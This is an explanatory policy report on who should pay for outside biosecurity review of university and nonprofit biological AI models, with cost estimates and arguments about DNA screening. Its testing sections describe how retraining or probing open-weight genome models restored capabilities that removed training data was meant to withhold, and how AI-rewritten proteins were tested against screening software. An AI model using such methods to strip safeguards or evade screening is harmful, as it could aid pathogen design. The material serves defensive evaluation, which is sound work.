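# Who should pay for third-party review of biological AI models built by universities and nonprofits

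## Biological AI models, who builds them and what third-party review means

Biological AI models are computer programs that learn from biological data, chiefly protein and DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules and genomes. Some authors call them biological design tools. University laboratories and nonprofit institutes build most of the published models, and many give them away. A model that helps design a medicine might also help someone design a pathogen, so some biosecurity researchers want an outside body to review the riskier models before release. Many academic developers lack the money for this review, and no country appears to run a fee scheme to cover it.

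### What the models do

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the shape a protein folds into largely determines what it does. Models learn from laboratory results how a protein's amino acid sequence relates to its shape. AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts the shape from the sequence. Its developers trained it on experimental structures of about 200,000 proteins from a public archive, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

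With RFdiffusion3, a protein model from the University of Washington, the user describes what a protein must do, such as grip a given stretch of DNA, and the model proposes a new structure to do it. It uses a method called diffusion. During training, the developers scramble the positions of atoms in known structures, and the model learns to put them back. To design a protein, the model starts with a random scatter of atoms and arranges them into a new structure while holding the user's requirements fixed. The university's Institute for Protein Design, in *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), suggests using the model to design enzymes that break down microplastics, proteins that switch genes on or off in gene therapy, and environmental sensors. The institute released the training code and the weights, which are the learned parameters that make the model work. Anyone can run and modify a model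 with open weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Evo 2 predicts DNA sequences in roughly the way a chatbot predicts text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world and can take in a million letters at a time. Because it has learned which letters tend to follow which, it can estimate how plausible a sequence is. A mutation that makes a gene much less plausible is more likely to be harmful, and Evo 2 can identify harmful variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1 without any training on that task. It can also write new DNA. The Arc Institute, the nonprofit that led the project, describes in *Evo 2* (2026) using the model to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics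 no longer cure. Of the 285 designs that the researchers tested, 16 multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria.

A phage of this kind poses no threat to people, but designing one means writing the genome of a working virus, and the method is not inherently limited to viruses that infect bacteria. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security singles out two possible harms for governance to address. A model might make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or it might help someone create new pathogens, or new variants of old ones, that could start a pandemic. For this reason, Arc excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data, and it reports that the model's attempts at proteins from human viruses are "effectively random". But if a model's weights are open, a skilled user can train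 it further on the missing data and restore some of the lost capability.

It is hard to say how much danger this adds today. A design has no effect until somebody makes it in a laboratory, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cautions that AI-generated designs may not be viable. Most of the phage designs failed, even for the people who built the model. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a survey of the field for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. The hazard also differs greatly between a model that scores farm-animal genes and one that writes viral genomes, which is one reason the cost of review is contentious.

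### Who builds them

The fullest public count is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, searched three academic databases for papers on biological models released since about September 2024 and got roughly 34,000 results. A language model screened the abstracts and then the full texts, and another extracted each system's name, size, training data, openness and any safeguards. The resulting dataset covers 1,196 models, with citation counts as of 2 February 2026. Staff reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand and checked every entry in which the software had found a safeguard. They did not check the other entries as closely, so any safeguard the software missed in a little-known paper is probably missing from the dataset.

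Universities produce the great majority of these models, followed by research institutes and companies. Among the 72 notable models, the order reverses and companies are far more prominent. A model could qualify as notable through a well-known developer, a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, more than 100 citations, a code repository with more than 1,000 stars, or Epoch AI's own judgement. Epoch AI also included frontier large language models built by companies, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are not biological AI models in the sense used here, because they learn mainly from general text. Excluding them would shrink the corporate lead, but Epoch AI does not report by how much.

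The organisation data are also incomplete. Epoch AI could identify an institution and a country for only about 72% of the models (865), using the affiliations listed on papers, which can miss contributors. The data include hardly any of the models that drug companies build and keep private. Epoch AI treats the institutional figures as broad patterns rather than precise counts. Universities probably do dominate the published literature, but the data don't support the same claim about all biological AI, including private models.

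Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of models, counting any formal process before the decision to release. It found tests of whether the model could perform some dangerous task for 2.3%, and safeguards of any kind for 3.2%. Frontier language models make up 60% of the models with risk assessments, and 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all other models.

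| What Epoch AI found documented | Share of all 1,196 models | Approximate number | Approximate number without frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 30 | 12 |
| Safeguards of any kind | 3.2% | 38 | 17 |

The counts in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages and reflect only what developers wrote down. A lab counts as having done nothing if it talked to a biosecurity colleague but left that out of the paper, or if it merely declared that the benefits outweighed the risks. The published figures also don't separate tests by the developer's own staff from tests by outsiders, so the number of biological models that have had a third-party review is unknown, though it is almost certainly no more than a few dozen.

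About one model in five (253) is an adapted version of an earlier one, which is relevant to how many reviews someone would have to pay for. Of these, 58 descend from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. The scale of training is relevant to who could pay. Where developers reported enough to estimate it, training ranged from about a day on one graphics processor to runs costing several million dollars.

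### What different developers can afford

Academic and nonprofit organisations differ widely in their means. Single university labs have the least, relying on grants that mostly pay for work already promised and leave little to spend freely. The Arc Institute gives a few selected university scientists $1 million in unrestricted funding over five years, or $200,000 a year. Teran adds that cuts to US research funding have left some labs able to continue existing projects but not start new ones. A lab in that position would have to pay for a review with money it could otherwise spend on salaries. The Institute for Protein Design, also a university group, is unusually well funded, with support from Microsoft, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the National Institutes of Health, among others.

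A consortium has some income of its own. Rosetta Commons is a legal agreement among more than 70 academic and industrial organisations that jointly develop the Rosetta molecular modelling software. The University of Washington licenses the software and manages the revenue for the members' benefit. Rosetta Commons reported in *The Future of Rosetta is Now* (2024) that the revenue met its budget and went mostly on conferences, training and technical infrastructure. It expected open-source release to disrupt that income and had set up a company, Levitate Bio, to bring in more. A consortium like this could perhaps pay for an occasional review out of money it now spends on its members. Whether it should pay is less clear, because Rosetta Commons distributes RFdiffusion3's code and weights but the Institute for Protein Design built the model.

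Some institutes have very rich donors. Arc's founding donors promised more than $650 million (Stanford News, 2021). The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, now called Biohub, has an operating budget of about $1 billion a year (Fortune, 2026), and in April 2026 it committed $500 million over five years to data and technology for modelling cells (Biohub, 2026). In November 2025 it took over EvolutionaryScale, a commercial AI company known for its protein models. Biohub (2025) announced only that the company's team would join, but Singh (2026), for Reuters, and Teran both call the deal an acquisition. Six months later Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model, and ESMFold2, a design tool. Biohub (2026) reports that in laboratory tests, between 36% and 88% of the small binding proteins designed with ESMFold2 stuck to their cancer and immune targets, depending on the target.

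The takeover moved a company's frontier work into a charity. Biohub is now legally a nonprofit, like most universities, so a rule that excused all nonprofits from paying would excuse an organisation that plans to run 10,000 graphics processors by 2028. Legal form is therefore a poor guide to ability to pay, and a sensible scheme would have to use budgets or the cost of training the model instead.

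### What counts as third-party review

Third-party review here means that a body other than the developer, and not under the developer's control, assesses a model's potential for misuse. The reviewer might be a government agency, a specialist nonprofit, a company or a university group outside the project. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI for biological risk, reviewed a general-purpose model before its release. It asked the model questions ranging from basic biology to practical laboratory troubleshooting, and judged how much the model could help an expert plan something harmful. A protein or genome model does not answer questions in that way, so a reviewer would need other tests.

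The better-resourced developers now assess their own models. Arc ran its own tests on Evo 2. Biohub has a safety team that examines its models before release, according to *ESM Cambrian*. The model card reproduced in Biohub's *ESMC 6B* describes tests of whether the model gives users new ability at specific tasks relevant to misuse, and Biohub used the results in deciding to release the weights. This work may be careful, and the people doing it know the model better than any outsider will, but the organisation that wants to publish the model also decides whether publishing it is safe.

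Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, argue that voluntary assessment will not be enough because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model builders seldom know much about biosecurity, and no standard method exists for judging the risk. They point out that scientists do not rely on voluntary ethical agreements to protect human research subjects or to govern the handling of live Ebola virus. An outside reviewer can supply the missing expertise, but without a standard method, two reviewers may disagree just as two developers would.

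A review that the developer pays for can count as third-party, provided the developer cannot dictate the methods or suppress the findings. Independence depends on who controls the review, and funding is only one way to gain control. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research network, told the federal government in EBRC (2024) that attempts to break a model's safeguards can run independently or with the developer's sponsorship. A sponsor may have little or no say in how the testers work, or may direct them to the weaknesses that worry it most.

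A funder's review of a research proposal also differs from third-party review, because the funder is deciding whether to support a plan, often years before the model exists. The funder can ask whether the applicants intend to train on data from dangerous viruses, but it cannot test what the finished model will do, which developers themselves often learn only after training. It could still make third-party review of the finished model a condition of the grant.

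### What the law requires

No US federal law requires developers of biological AI models to obtain third-party review. As of 16 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the programme that controls a list of dangerous agents and toxins. The White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, takes part. A second policy, of 5 November 2026, requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check their customers and orders. It applies to DNA companies and their customers, but not necessarily to developers of the design software.

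The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that companies also download may not fit that exemption, but its developer would have to evaluate its safety only if it counted as a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when a general-purpose model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about ten times as many as the largest biology-specific runs that Epoch AI found. At the end of 2025, no UK statute required outside review of biological models, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI by agreement with the developers. In all three places, a university lab could therefore publish a new protein model without any outside body having examined it for misuse.

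### The four ways of paying

There are four main arrangements for funding a third-party review. Under developer-pays, the organisation that builds the model hires and pays the reviewer. In government-funded review, general taxation covers the cost and the developer pays nothing, whether an agency or a contractor does the work. In funder-mandated review, a research funder makes the review a condition of a grant, which may or may not include money for it. Under a user-fee system, developers or others in the regulated industry pay a charge, set by rule, into a common fund for reviews.

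The term "user fee" comes from drug regulation, where the "user" is the company that uses the regulator's services. A levy on people who use a biological model is a separate idea.

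## What a review involves and what it costs

The reviewer's work is much the same whoever pays for it. The reviewer first reads what the developer has published. If that raises concern, the reviewer tests the model on a computer, checks whether its safeguards survive modification and, in a few cases, has a laboratory make some harmless designs to see whether they work. Costs range from little for the reading to a great deal for the laboratory work. Nobody appears to have published the price of a complete third-party review of a biological AI model, so any estimate has to rely on the prices of similar work.

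### Triage from published documents

Triage is a quick first assessment to decide which models need a full review. The reviewer reads the paper, the code repository and the model card, which is the developer's summary of the model and its training. The reviewer uses these to judge what the model could contribute to a harmful project, how well it works and who can access it. Nearly all the cost is expert time. The reviewer doesn't run the model, so there is no computing to pay for. The documents are already public, though a list of the most worrying models may need protection.

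The Global Risk Index is an example of large-scale triage. RAND Europe, the European arm of the policy research organisation RAND, built it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team first defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, genome design and experiment planning. It found 1,131 tools, or 1,107 according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The team then picked 57 state-of-the-art tools and scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

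RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 called for no immediate action. Percentages given by Chan and colleagues imply that eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. The index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how easy it was to obtain, so developers do not seem to have been holding back the riskier tools.

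The team deliberately chose advanced tools, so the 23% rated red does not describe biological models in general. Red and amber tools together make up about 2.5% of everything the search found, though the true share could be higher because nobody scored the tools outside the 57. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, such as computational testing, so a red rating is only a reason to look harder. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it covers. Withholding the names is sensible for security, but it means a university lab cannot look up whether its own model was rated red.

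RAND is now turning this one-off exercise into a standing service. Its planned Risk Index Observatory would search the web automatically for new tools, and a specialised language model would read their technical descriptions and sort them for expert review. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would see the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters, and suggest voluntary safeguards. If both work, triage could become very cheap. However, the calculator's estimate would depend on what developers enter, and RAND does not intend the calculator to serve as a safety certificate.

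### Testing the model on a computer

A paper may not describe everything a model can do, and its authors may not know. The next step is therefore to run the model on tasks that would matter to someone planning misuse. The reviewer needs test data with known answers for these tasks, an expert who can tell a meaningful score from a lucky one, and enough computing power to run the model.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of such tests for genome models, called BioRiskEval, and tried it on a smaller version of Evo 2. The tests measure how well the model predicts the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people, whether its scores for individual mutations agree with existing laboratory measurements, and whether its internal calculations carry information about how severe a virus is. They all use public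 data, so a reviewer can score the model without having it design anything new.

The computing was cheap. The retraining runs for which the paper gives a figure took at most a few tens of hours on one high-end graphics processor, or under $100 at an assumed $3 an hour. The expensive part was the labour of the 13 authors, from five organisations, who built the tests. They have published the code, so the next reviewer of a genome model can start from it.

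General-purpose AI models often cost more to test than biological ones. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of testing nine models on nine benchmarks at $40,000, or about $500 per model per benchmark, though costs vary enormously between tests. Testing a very large biological model could cost nearly as much, but most biological models are much smaller.

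### Checking whether safeguards survive modification

If a model's weights are open, the reviewer also has to test what a determined user could do, by retraining the model on data the developer left out and searching it for knowledge the developer tried to withhold.

BioRiskEval produced its main finding here. Arc had excluded viruses that infect people from Evo 2's training data, but Wei and colleagues found that in some cases a little retraining on related viruses quickly restored the model's ability to predict the missing ones. Retraining on more distant relatives restored much less of that ability. They also found that a simple statistical tool could extract useful predictions from the model's internal calculations without any retraining. Leaving out dangerous data is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. But the recovered ability was modest. The model's mutation scores had a correlation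 of only about 0.16 with laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wei and colleagues do not think the model poses a real-world threat at this level.

A reviewer can't easily tell when to stop. One who fails after two days has learned less than one who fails after a month, so the strength of the conclusion depends partly on the budget. Security also costs more here, because the reviewer may end up with a more hazardous version of the model than the one the developer plans to release. Someone has to keep that version on a controlled computer and delete it afterwards.

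Developers may hesitate to hand over weights or data before release because they have secrets to protect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing securely across organisations. CAISI says the work will cover secure, privacy-preserving evaluation. Such software might eventually cut the cost of handling sensitive models, but for now a reviewer should budget for secure machines and vetted staff.

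### Laboratory tests with harmless stand-ins

Computer tests can only predict whether a design would work. To find out, someone has to make it, and nobody wants a reviewer to make a toxin or a dangerous virus. Wet-lab testing therefore uses harmless proteins that pose a similar design problem.

A study done entirely on computers had suggested that AI tools could rewrite a protein of concern so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss it, while the protein kept its predicted shape. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, rewrote safe proteins in the same way and tested them in the laboratory. Many design tools produced convincing predicted structures, but the proteins did not necessarily work. The tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity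 and evaded the software.

In this case, laboratory testing made the danger look smaller, a result a developer might be glad to pay for. The testing also required what the authors call a "significant investment of time, technical skill, and resources". Newer models may do better, so a result like this is useful only for a limited time.

Some laboratory studies test people instead of designs. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried a harmless procedure, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The paper warns that such studies are hard to carry out well and can take months to plan and run. They suit chatbots, which give instructions, but for a protein design model, testing the designs is usually more informative.

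### Why tests built for chatbots do not transfer

Reviewers of biological models mostly can't use the methods that chatbot testers have developed over several years, though borrowing them would save a great deal. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes red-teaming, a common method, as trying to draw unacceptable answers out of a chatbot. A virologist can read such an answer and say whether it would help an attacker, but a protein model returns a string of letters or a set of atomic coordinates, and nobody can judge the danger by reading it.

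*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the benchmarks judge harm mainly from ordinary language and lack the software needed to assess a biological sequence, such as programs that predict its structure or classify it as toxic. Zakaria adds that existing frameworks concentrate on content filters and refusals. Tests of refusals don't apply to a typical protein model, because it isn't built to refuse requests.

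A reviewer also cannot safely approve a small model without examining it because, according to GovAI, it is an open question how well computing power tracks a biological tool's capability or risk.

Tests built for one class of biological model are hard to reuse on another. To compare Evo 2 with a protein model, Wei and colleagues had to translate protein data into DNA letters and score each model with a different method. Testing a model of gene activity inside cells would require different data. Even for genome models, Wei and colleagues' tests are incomplete. The severity test covers only influenza A, and no test covers which hosts a virus can infect.

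SecureBio can offer its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, for many general-purpose models. A test set for protein design models works only for those models, and few of them need a full review. Its cost therefore falls on a small number of reviews, which keeps the price of each one high.

### What similar work has cost

Government contracts are the best public evidence on price, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the AI Security Institute, has signed several relevant ones. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) describes the contract closest to an audit, under which the French organisation SaferAI reviews the institute's methods of assessing risk. Under DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte writes test questions and marking schemes, supplies expert scores for comparison, and supports studies of human users. Under an older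 contract, *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), DSIT paid Imperial College's consulting company to run a laboratory trial comparing help from a chatbot, an internet search and a human expert. The institute also offers grants for outside research, within limits set out in AI Security Institute (2025).

In the United States, CAISI chose five organisations to develop chemical and biological tests, with a ceiling of $3 million, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) and Signature Science (2025), one of the five. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the orders are a better guide to actual spending. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists an order to SecureBio.

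The European Commission put €9.08 million into a tender for AI safety work, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. One of its six parts covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives its value. The group that won this part will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

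| Work | Buyer or funder | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods | DSIT | October 2025 | £63,543 |
| Grant for one outside research project | AI Security Institute | 2025 | £50,000–£200,000 |
| Laboratory trial of chatbot help | DSIT | August 2024 | £210,281 |
| One order for chemical and biological tests | CAISI | October 2025 | $331,800 |
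| Chemical and biological chatbot tests | DSIT | February 2025 | £950,000 |
| Tests and risk models for four kinds of weapon, over three years | European Commission | 2025–2026 | €1.8 million |

Most of this money went on building tests for general-purpose models, and none of it clearly paid for a review of a single biological model. The prices still give an idea of scale. Having a few experts read and assess documents costs tens of thousands of pounds, a modest laboratory study costs a couple of hundred thousand, and a new set of tests can cost more than either.

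Good tests also need material the model has not seen in training, which can be expensive. An evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that a harder cybersecurity test would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The biological equivalent would be unpublished laboratory measurements, which someone would have to produce.

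### Who can do the work

The contracts also suggest that few organisations can do this work. DSIT received three bids for the £950,000 contract, two for the laboratory trial and one for the review of methods. It did not invite other bids for the review, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons". Several organisations appear more than once. SecureBio has the CAISI order and, according to SecureBio (2026), belongs to the European group, along with SaferAI. Deloitte companies hold the British contract and a place among CAISI's five.

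Job advertisements describe the skills reviewers need. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closes in September 2026, requires hands-on work with biological models, strong machine-learning engineering and enough biology to judge whether a result makes sense. The successful candidate must also pass the UK's most demanding security vetting, which typically requires about ten years' residence. Most salary offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year.

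CAISI has advertised a similar job under a rule for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase describes a whole occupation, in this case an information technology grade, so it is limited evidence of a shortage of biology specialists. Nobody seems to have counted how many people could lead a review of a biological model. Testers of general-purpose models are already short of time, and some told Axios that they now get days with a new model, down from weeks.

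### A worked estimate

The figures below are assumptions based on those prices, and a real programme could easily cost half or twice as much. A day of expert time costs about $1,250, assuming a salary of £105,000, the middle of the AI Security Institute's range. That salary is doubled to cover pensions, managers and secure offices, divided by 220 working days and converted at $1.30 to the pound. At that rate, SaferAI's contract would have paid for roughly 67 days of work, which seems plausible for a careful review of one organisation's methods.

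| Step | Assumed work | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Half an expert day, with software doing the first reading | $625 |
| Computer tests, using an existing test set | 20 expert days, $2,000 of computing, $3,000 of secure data handling | $30,000 |
| Tests of modified versions | 12 expert days, $3,000 of computing, $2,000 of secure data handling | $20,000 |
| Report and discussion with the developer | 8 expert days | $10,000 |
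| Laboratory tests | One round of harmless designs | $150,000 |

A full review on a computer would therefore cost about $60,000, and one with laboratory tests about $210,000. The laboratory figure is between the roughly $111,000 that DSIT expected to go to laboratory subcontractors (9% of Deloitte's contract) and the roughly $273,000 price of the Imperial trial. It is the least certain number in the table because neither job involved testing protein designs.

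The annual cost depends mainly on how many models get a full review. Epoch AI's count of 1,196 models is hard to convert into a yearly rate, so suppose that developers release 800 a year. Suppose also that triage sends 5% of them, or 40, to full review, and that ten of those go on to the laboratory. The 5% is about twice the combined share of red and amber tools in RAND's whole pool.

| Policy | Triage | Full reviews on a computer | Laboratory tests | Total per year |
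|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 800, with laboratory tests for 10 | None | $48 million | $1.5 million | $49.5 million |
| Triage all 800, review 40, with laboratory tests for 10 | $0.5 million | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | $4.4 million |

Triage cuts the cost of review by about nine-tenths. Reviewing all 800 models and sending every one to the laboratory would cost $168 million. Even under much stricter triage, with 23% of models needing a full review (the red share among RAND's 57 advanced tools) and a quarter of those going to the laboratory, the total would be about $18 million.

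Finding enough reviewers may be harder than finding the money. Forty days of expert work on each of 800 models would occupy about 145 people full time, while a programme with triage would need about nine. Governments are advertising for such specialists one post at a time, so a programme that reviewed every model might be unable to hire enough of them even if it were fully funded.

Triage saves money, but it will miss something. A reader who spends half a day on a paper may not detect a dangerous ability that the paper does not mention. The programme would need some check to know how often this happens and whether triage was working. It could fully review ten models a year, chosen at random from those that triage had cleared, for about $600,000.

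These totals exclude the fixed cost of building the tests. Suppose one set of tests costs $600,000, a figure between CAISI's order and Deloitte's contract, and a programme needs eight sets, one for each of RAND's categories. Building them would cost $4.8 million, or $1.6 million a year if newer models make each set obsolete after three years. With this included, the programme with triage would cost about $6 million a year and universal review about $51 million a year.

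Selective review lowers the programme's total cost but raises the cost of each review, because fewer models share the fixed cost of the tests. The tests add $2,000 to each review if there are 800 reviews, and $40,000 if there are 40. A scheme could also charge the full fixed cost to the first developer that needs the tests. The lab with the first model of its kind would then owe $660,000 for a computer-based review, and the next lab, using the same tests, would owe $60,000.

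## The case for exempting most academic models from review

Supporters of exempting most academic models argue that these models need no review, so no one would have to pay for it. Reviewing only the models that raise concern might cost about $6 million a year, compared with about $51 million for reviewing every new one. Supporters accept that a few models may be dangerous, but they doubt that reviewing all the others would find much, and some would rather spend the money on checking orders for synthetic DNA.

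### The argument for a narrow scope

Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) made this case to the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*. They work with Rosetta Commons, a protein-modelling consortium. Its director endorsed the response, but the response is not the consortium's official position.

Curtis and colleagues call reviewing every model "both impractical and unnecessary". They argue that the tools do such different jobs that no single set of tests would suit them all, and that few models are likely to help give a pathogen properties that seriously threaten public health. They would evaluate only those few and ask how much each adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

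If review depended on what a model adds, much academic work would be exempt, because many papers improve only slightly on a published method. But ten small improvements, each exempt, can add up to a large one. Researchers also use these tools in sequence, so a reviewer who examines them separately may miss what they can do together. The response does consider whether chatbots could help a novice connect the tools, and concludes that they would add little for a determined expert. That conclusion relied on tests of GPT-4, which is far less capable than current models.

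A limit based on computing power could exempt models with more potential for misuse than some it covers, although it would be free to apply because developers know how much they used. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government if they used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train a model mainly on biological data. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), compares two well-known models with that limit. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations, more than the limit. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and so may have more potential for misuse, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than 1/450 of the limit. GEMME, an even smaller model, predicts the effects of mutations, including those in viral proteins. It trains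 on a laptop in minutes, yet it ranked tenth of 72 models in a public comparison.

These examples are evidence against using a model's size either to identify dangerous models or to exempt harmless ones. A university that wants an exemption would need evidence of what its model can do, because a low training cost isn't enough.

Curtis and colleagues also stress that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it. Making a new biological agent takes skill, money and intent, which reduces the number of plausible attackers. The White House policy of July 2026 follows similar reasoning. It applies once researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer work, according to the Congressional Research Service.

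Rivera agrees about the physical step but expects it to protect people less over time. Designers today must usually make and test many candidates to find one that works, and better models would shorten that search. *用AI造出新病毒意味着什么？* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the AI-designed bacteriophages, describes a similar disagreement. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argue that AI can now write viral genomes and that the task is to prevent serious harm, partly through legislation. Oliver Crook of Oxford University points out that the new phages closely resemble natural ones, and that nobody yet knows whether the method would work as well for other kinds of virus.

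Unnecessary restrictions could also hold back useful research. Curtis and colleagues mention a COVID-19 vaccine, approved in South Korea and the United Kingdom, that was made with computationally designed proteins. The vaccine is good evidence that the field is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a few weeks of review would have delayed the vaccine.

### What the Rosetta survey found

The response includes a small survey. The organisers shared it by QR code at a Rosetta conference in Denmark in November 2024, then posted it in the consortium's online workspace. Between 48 and 54 people answered each published question. About three-quarters of the responses came in during the conference, and most respondents were from Europe.

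Most respondents knew at least a moderate amount about biosecurity and felt able to judge the risks of their own work. About half had been concerned by the safety or security implications of at least one published article. Respondents disagreed widely on whether such concerns sometimes justify limiting access to a protein design tool, and most did not find the justifications given so far credible. Some researchers suspect companies of citing safety to protect commercial secrets. Google DeepMind strengthened that suspicion in 2024 when it published AlphaFold 3 without the weights and then, after an open letter of protest, promised to release them within six months.

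The sample was not random, because people chose whether to scan the code, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for a result of 50%. The survey is decent evidence that some people in this community worry about published research and that some distrust restrictions. It can't establish how common either view is among protein designers, let alone among people who build genome models. None of the published questions were about third-party review or who should pay for it.

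The survey respondents' confidence is also weak evidence that labs can review themselves. When asked how they had evaluated biosecurity in their work, some described checking individual proteins, for example for toxicity. None gave an example of assessing a model, although many may use models without building any.

### Access controls and review fees

Rivera argues that managed access would be "cost-prohibitive for most academic groups". Under managed access, the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users run the model over the internet. A lab would need servers for those users, staff to build and maintain the service, and a way to decide which users to approve. Grants would probably not cover these costs, which Rivera does not estimate.

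This claim concerns access controls, and only part of it applies to a review fee. Hosting is a continuing expense that grows with the number of users, so a popular free model could cost its developer the most. A review happens once per version, costs perhaps $60,000 without laboratory tests, and doesn't require the lab to run a service afterwards. The budget problem still applies, since a grant with no money for servers is unlikely to have any for a review. The scientific objection is that managed access prevents other researchers from retraining a model or building on it, which mostly doesn't apply to review because a model that passes can still have open weights.

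If a reviewer advised against open release, the lab would have to pay for hosting as well as the review, or shelve the model. Curtis and colleagues warn that such controls could leave a small group's model unavailable to anyone, and they want outside support wherever controls are justified. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk models.

Rivera supports exempting most academic models from review, but not all of them. Rivera asks the White House to define a narrow class of computational pathogen research. For projects in that class, the applicant's institution would review the risks before an agency awarded a grant, and the finished model would be tested before its release.

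### Spending the money on DNA screening instead

Screening orders for synthetic DNA has an advantage over reviewing models because a supplier can check a design no matter which model produced it, including a foreign or private model that no reviewer has seen.

Nucleic acid synthesis screening has broad support. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published in the biotechnology magazine GEN. EBRC (2025) told the White House that it "strongly supports" a screening policy. Curtis and colleagues want federal money for better screening software, and suggest that getting suppliers around the world to screen at all may be even more urgent.

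Exempting a university lab from a review fee does not, however, pay for any screening. Only a government or foundation that could fund either reviews or screening has to choose between them. The US government faces that choice now. Under the policy of November 2026, NIST must write the screening standards and test the software, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will come through, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Public money might therefore do more good at NIST than in reviews of hundreds of low-risk models.

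The main weakness of screening today is its coverage. The US policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and even then a privately funded outsider who downloads a university's open model will not have to use a certified supplier. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap.

A later president could also change the policy. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, tied screening to federal funding under the 2023 AI order and reversed course in 2025. Other countries are at different stages. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening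 to keep access to the US market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers. Even if the world met that target, up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen both.

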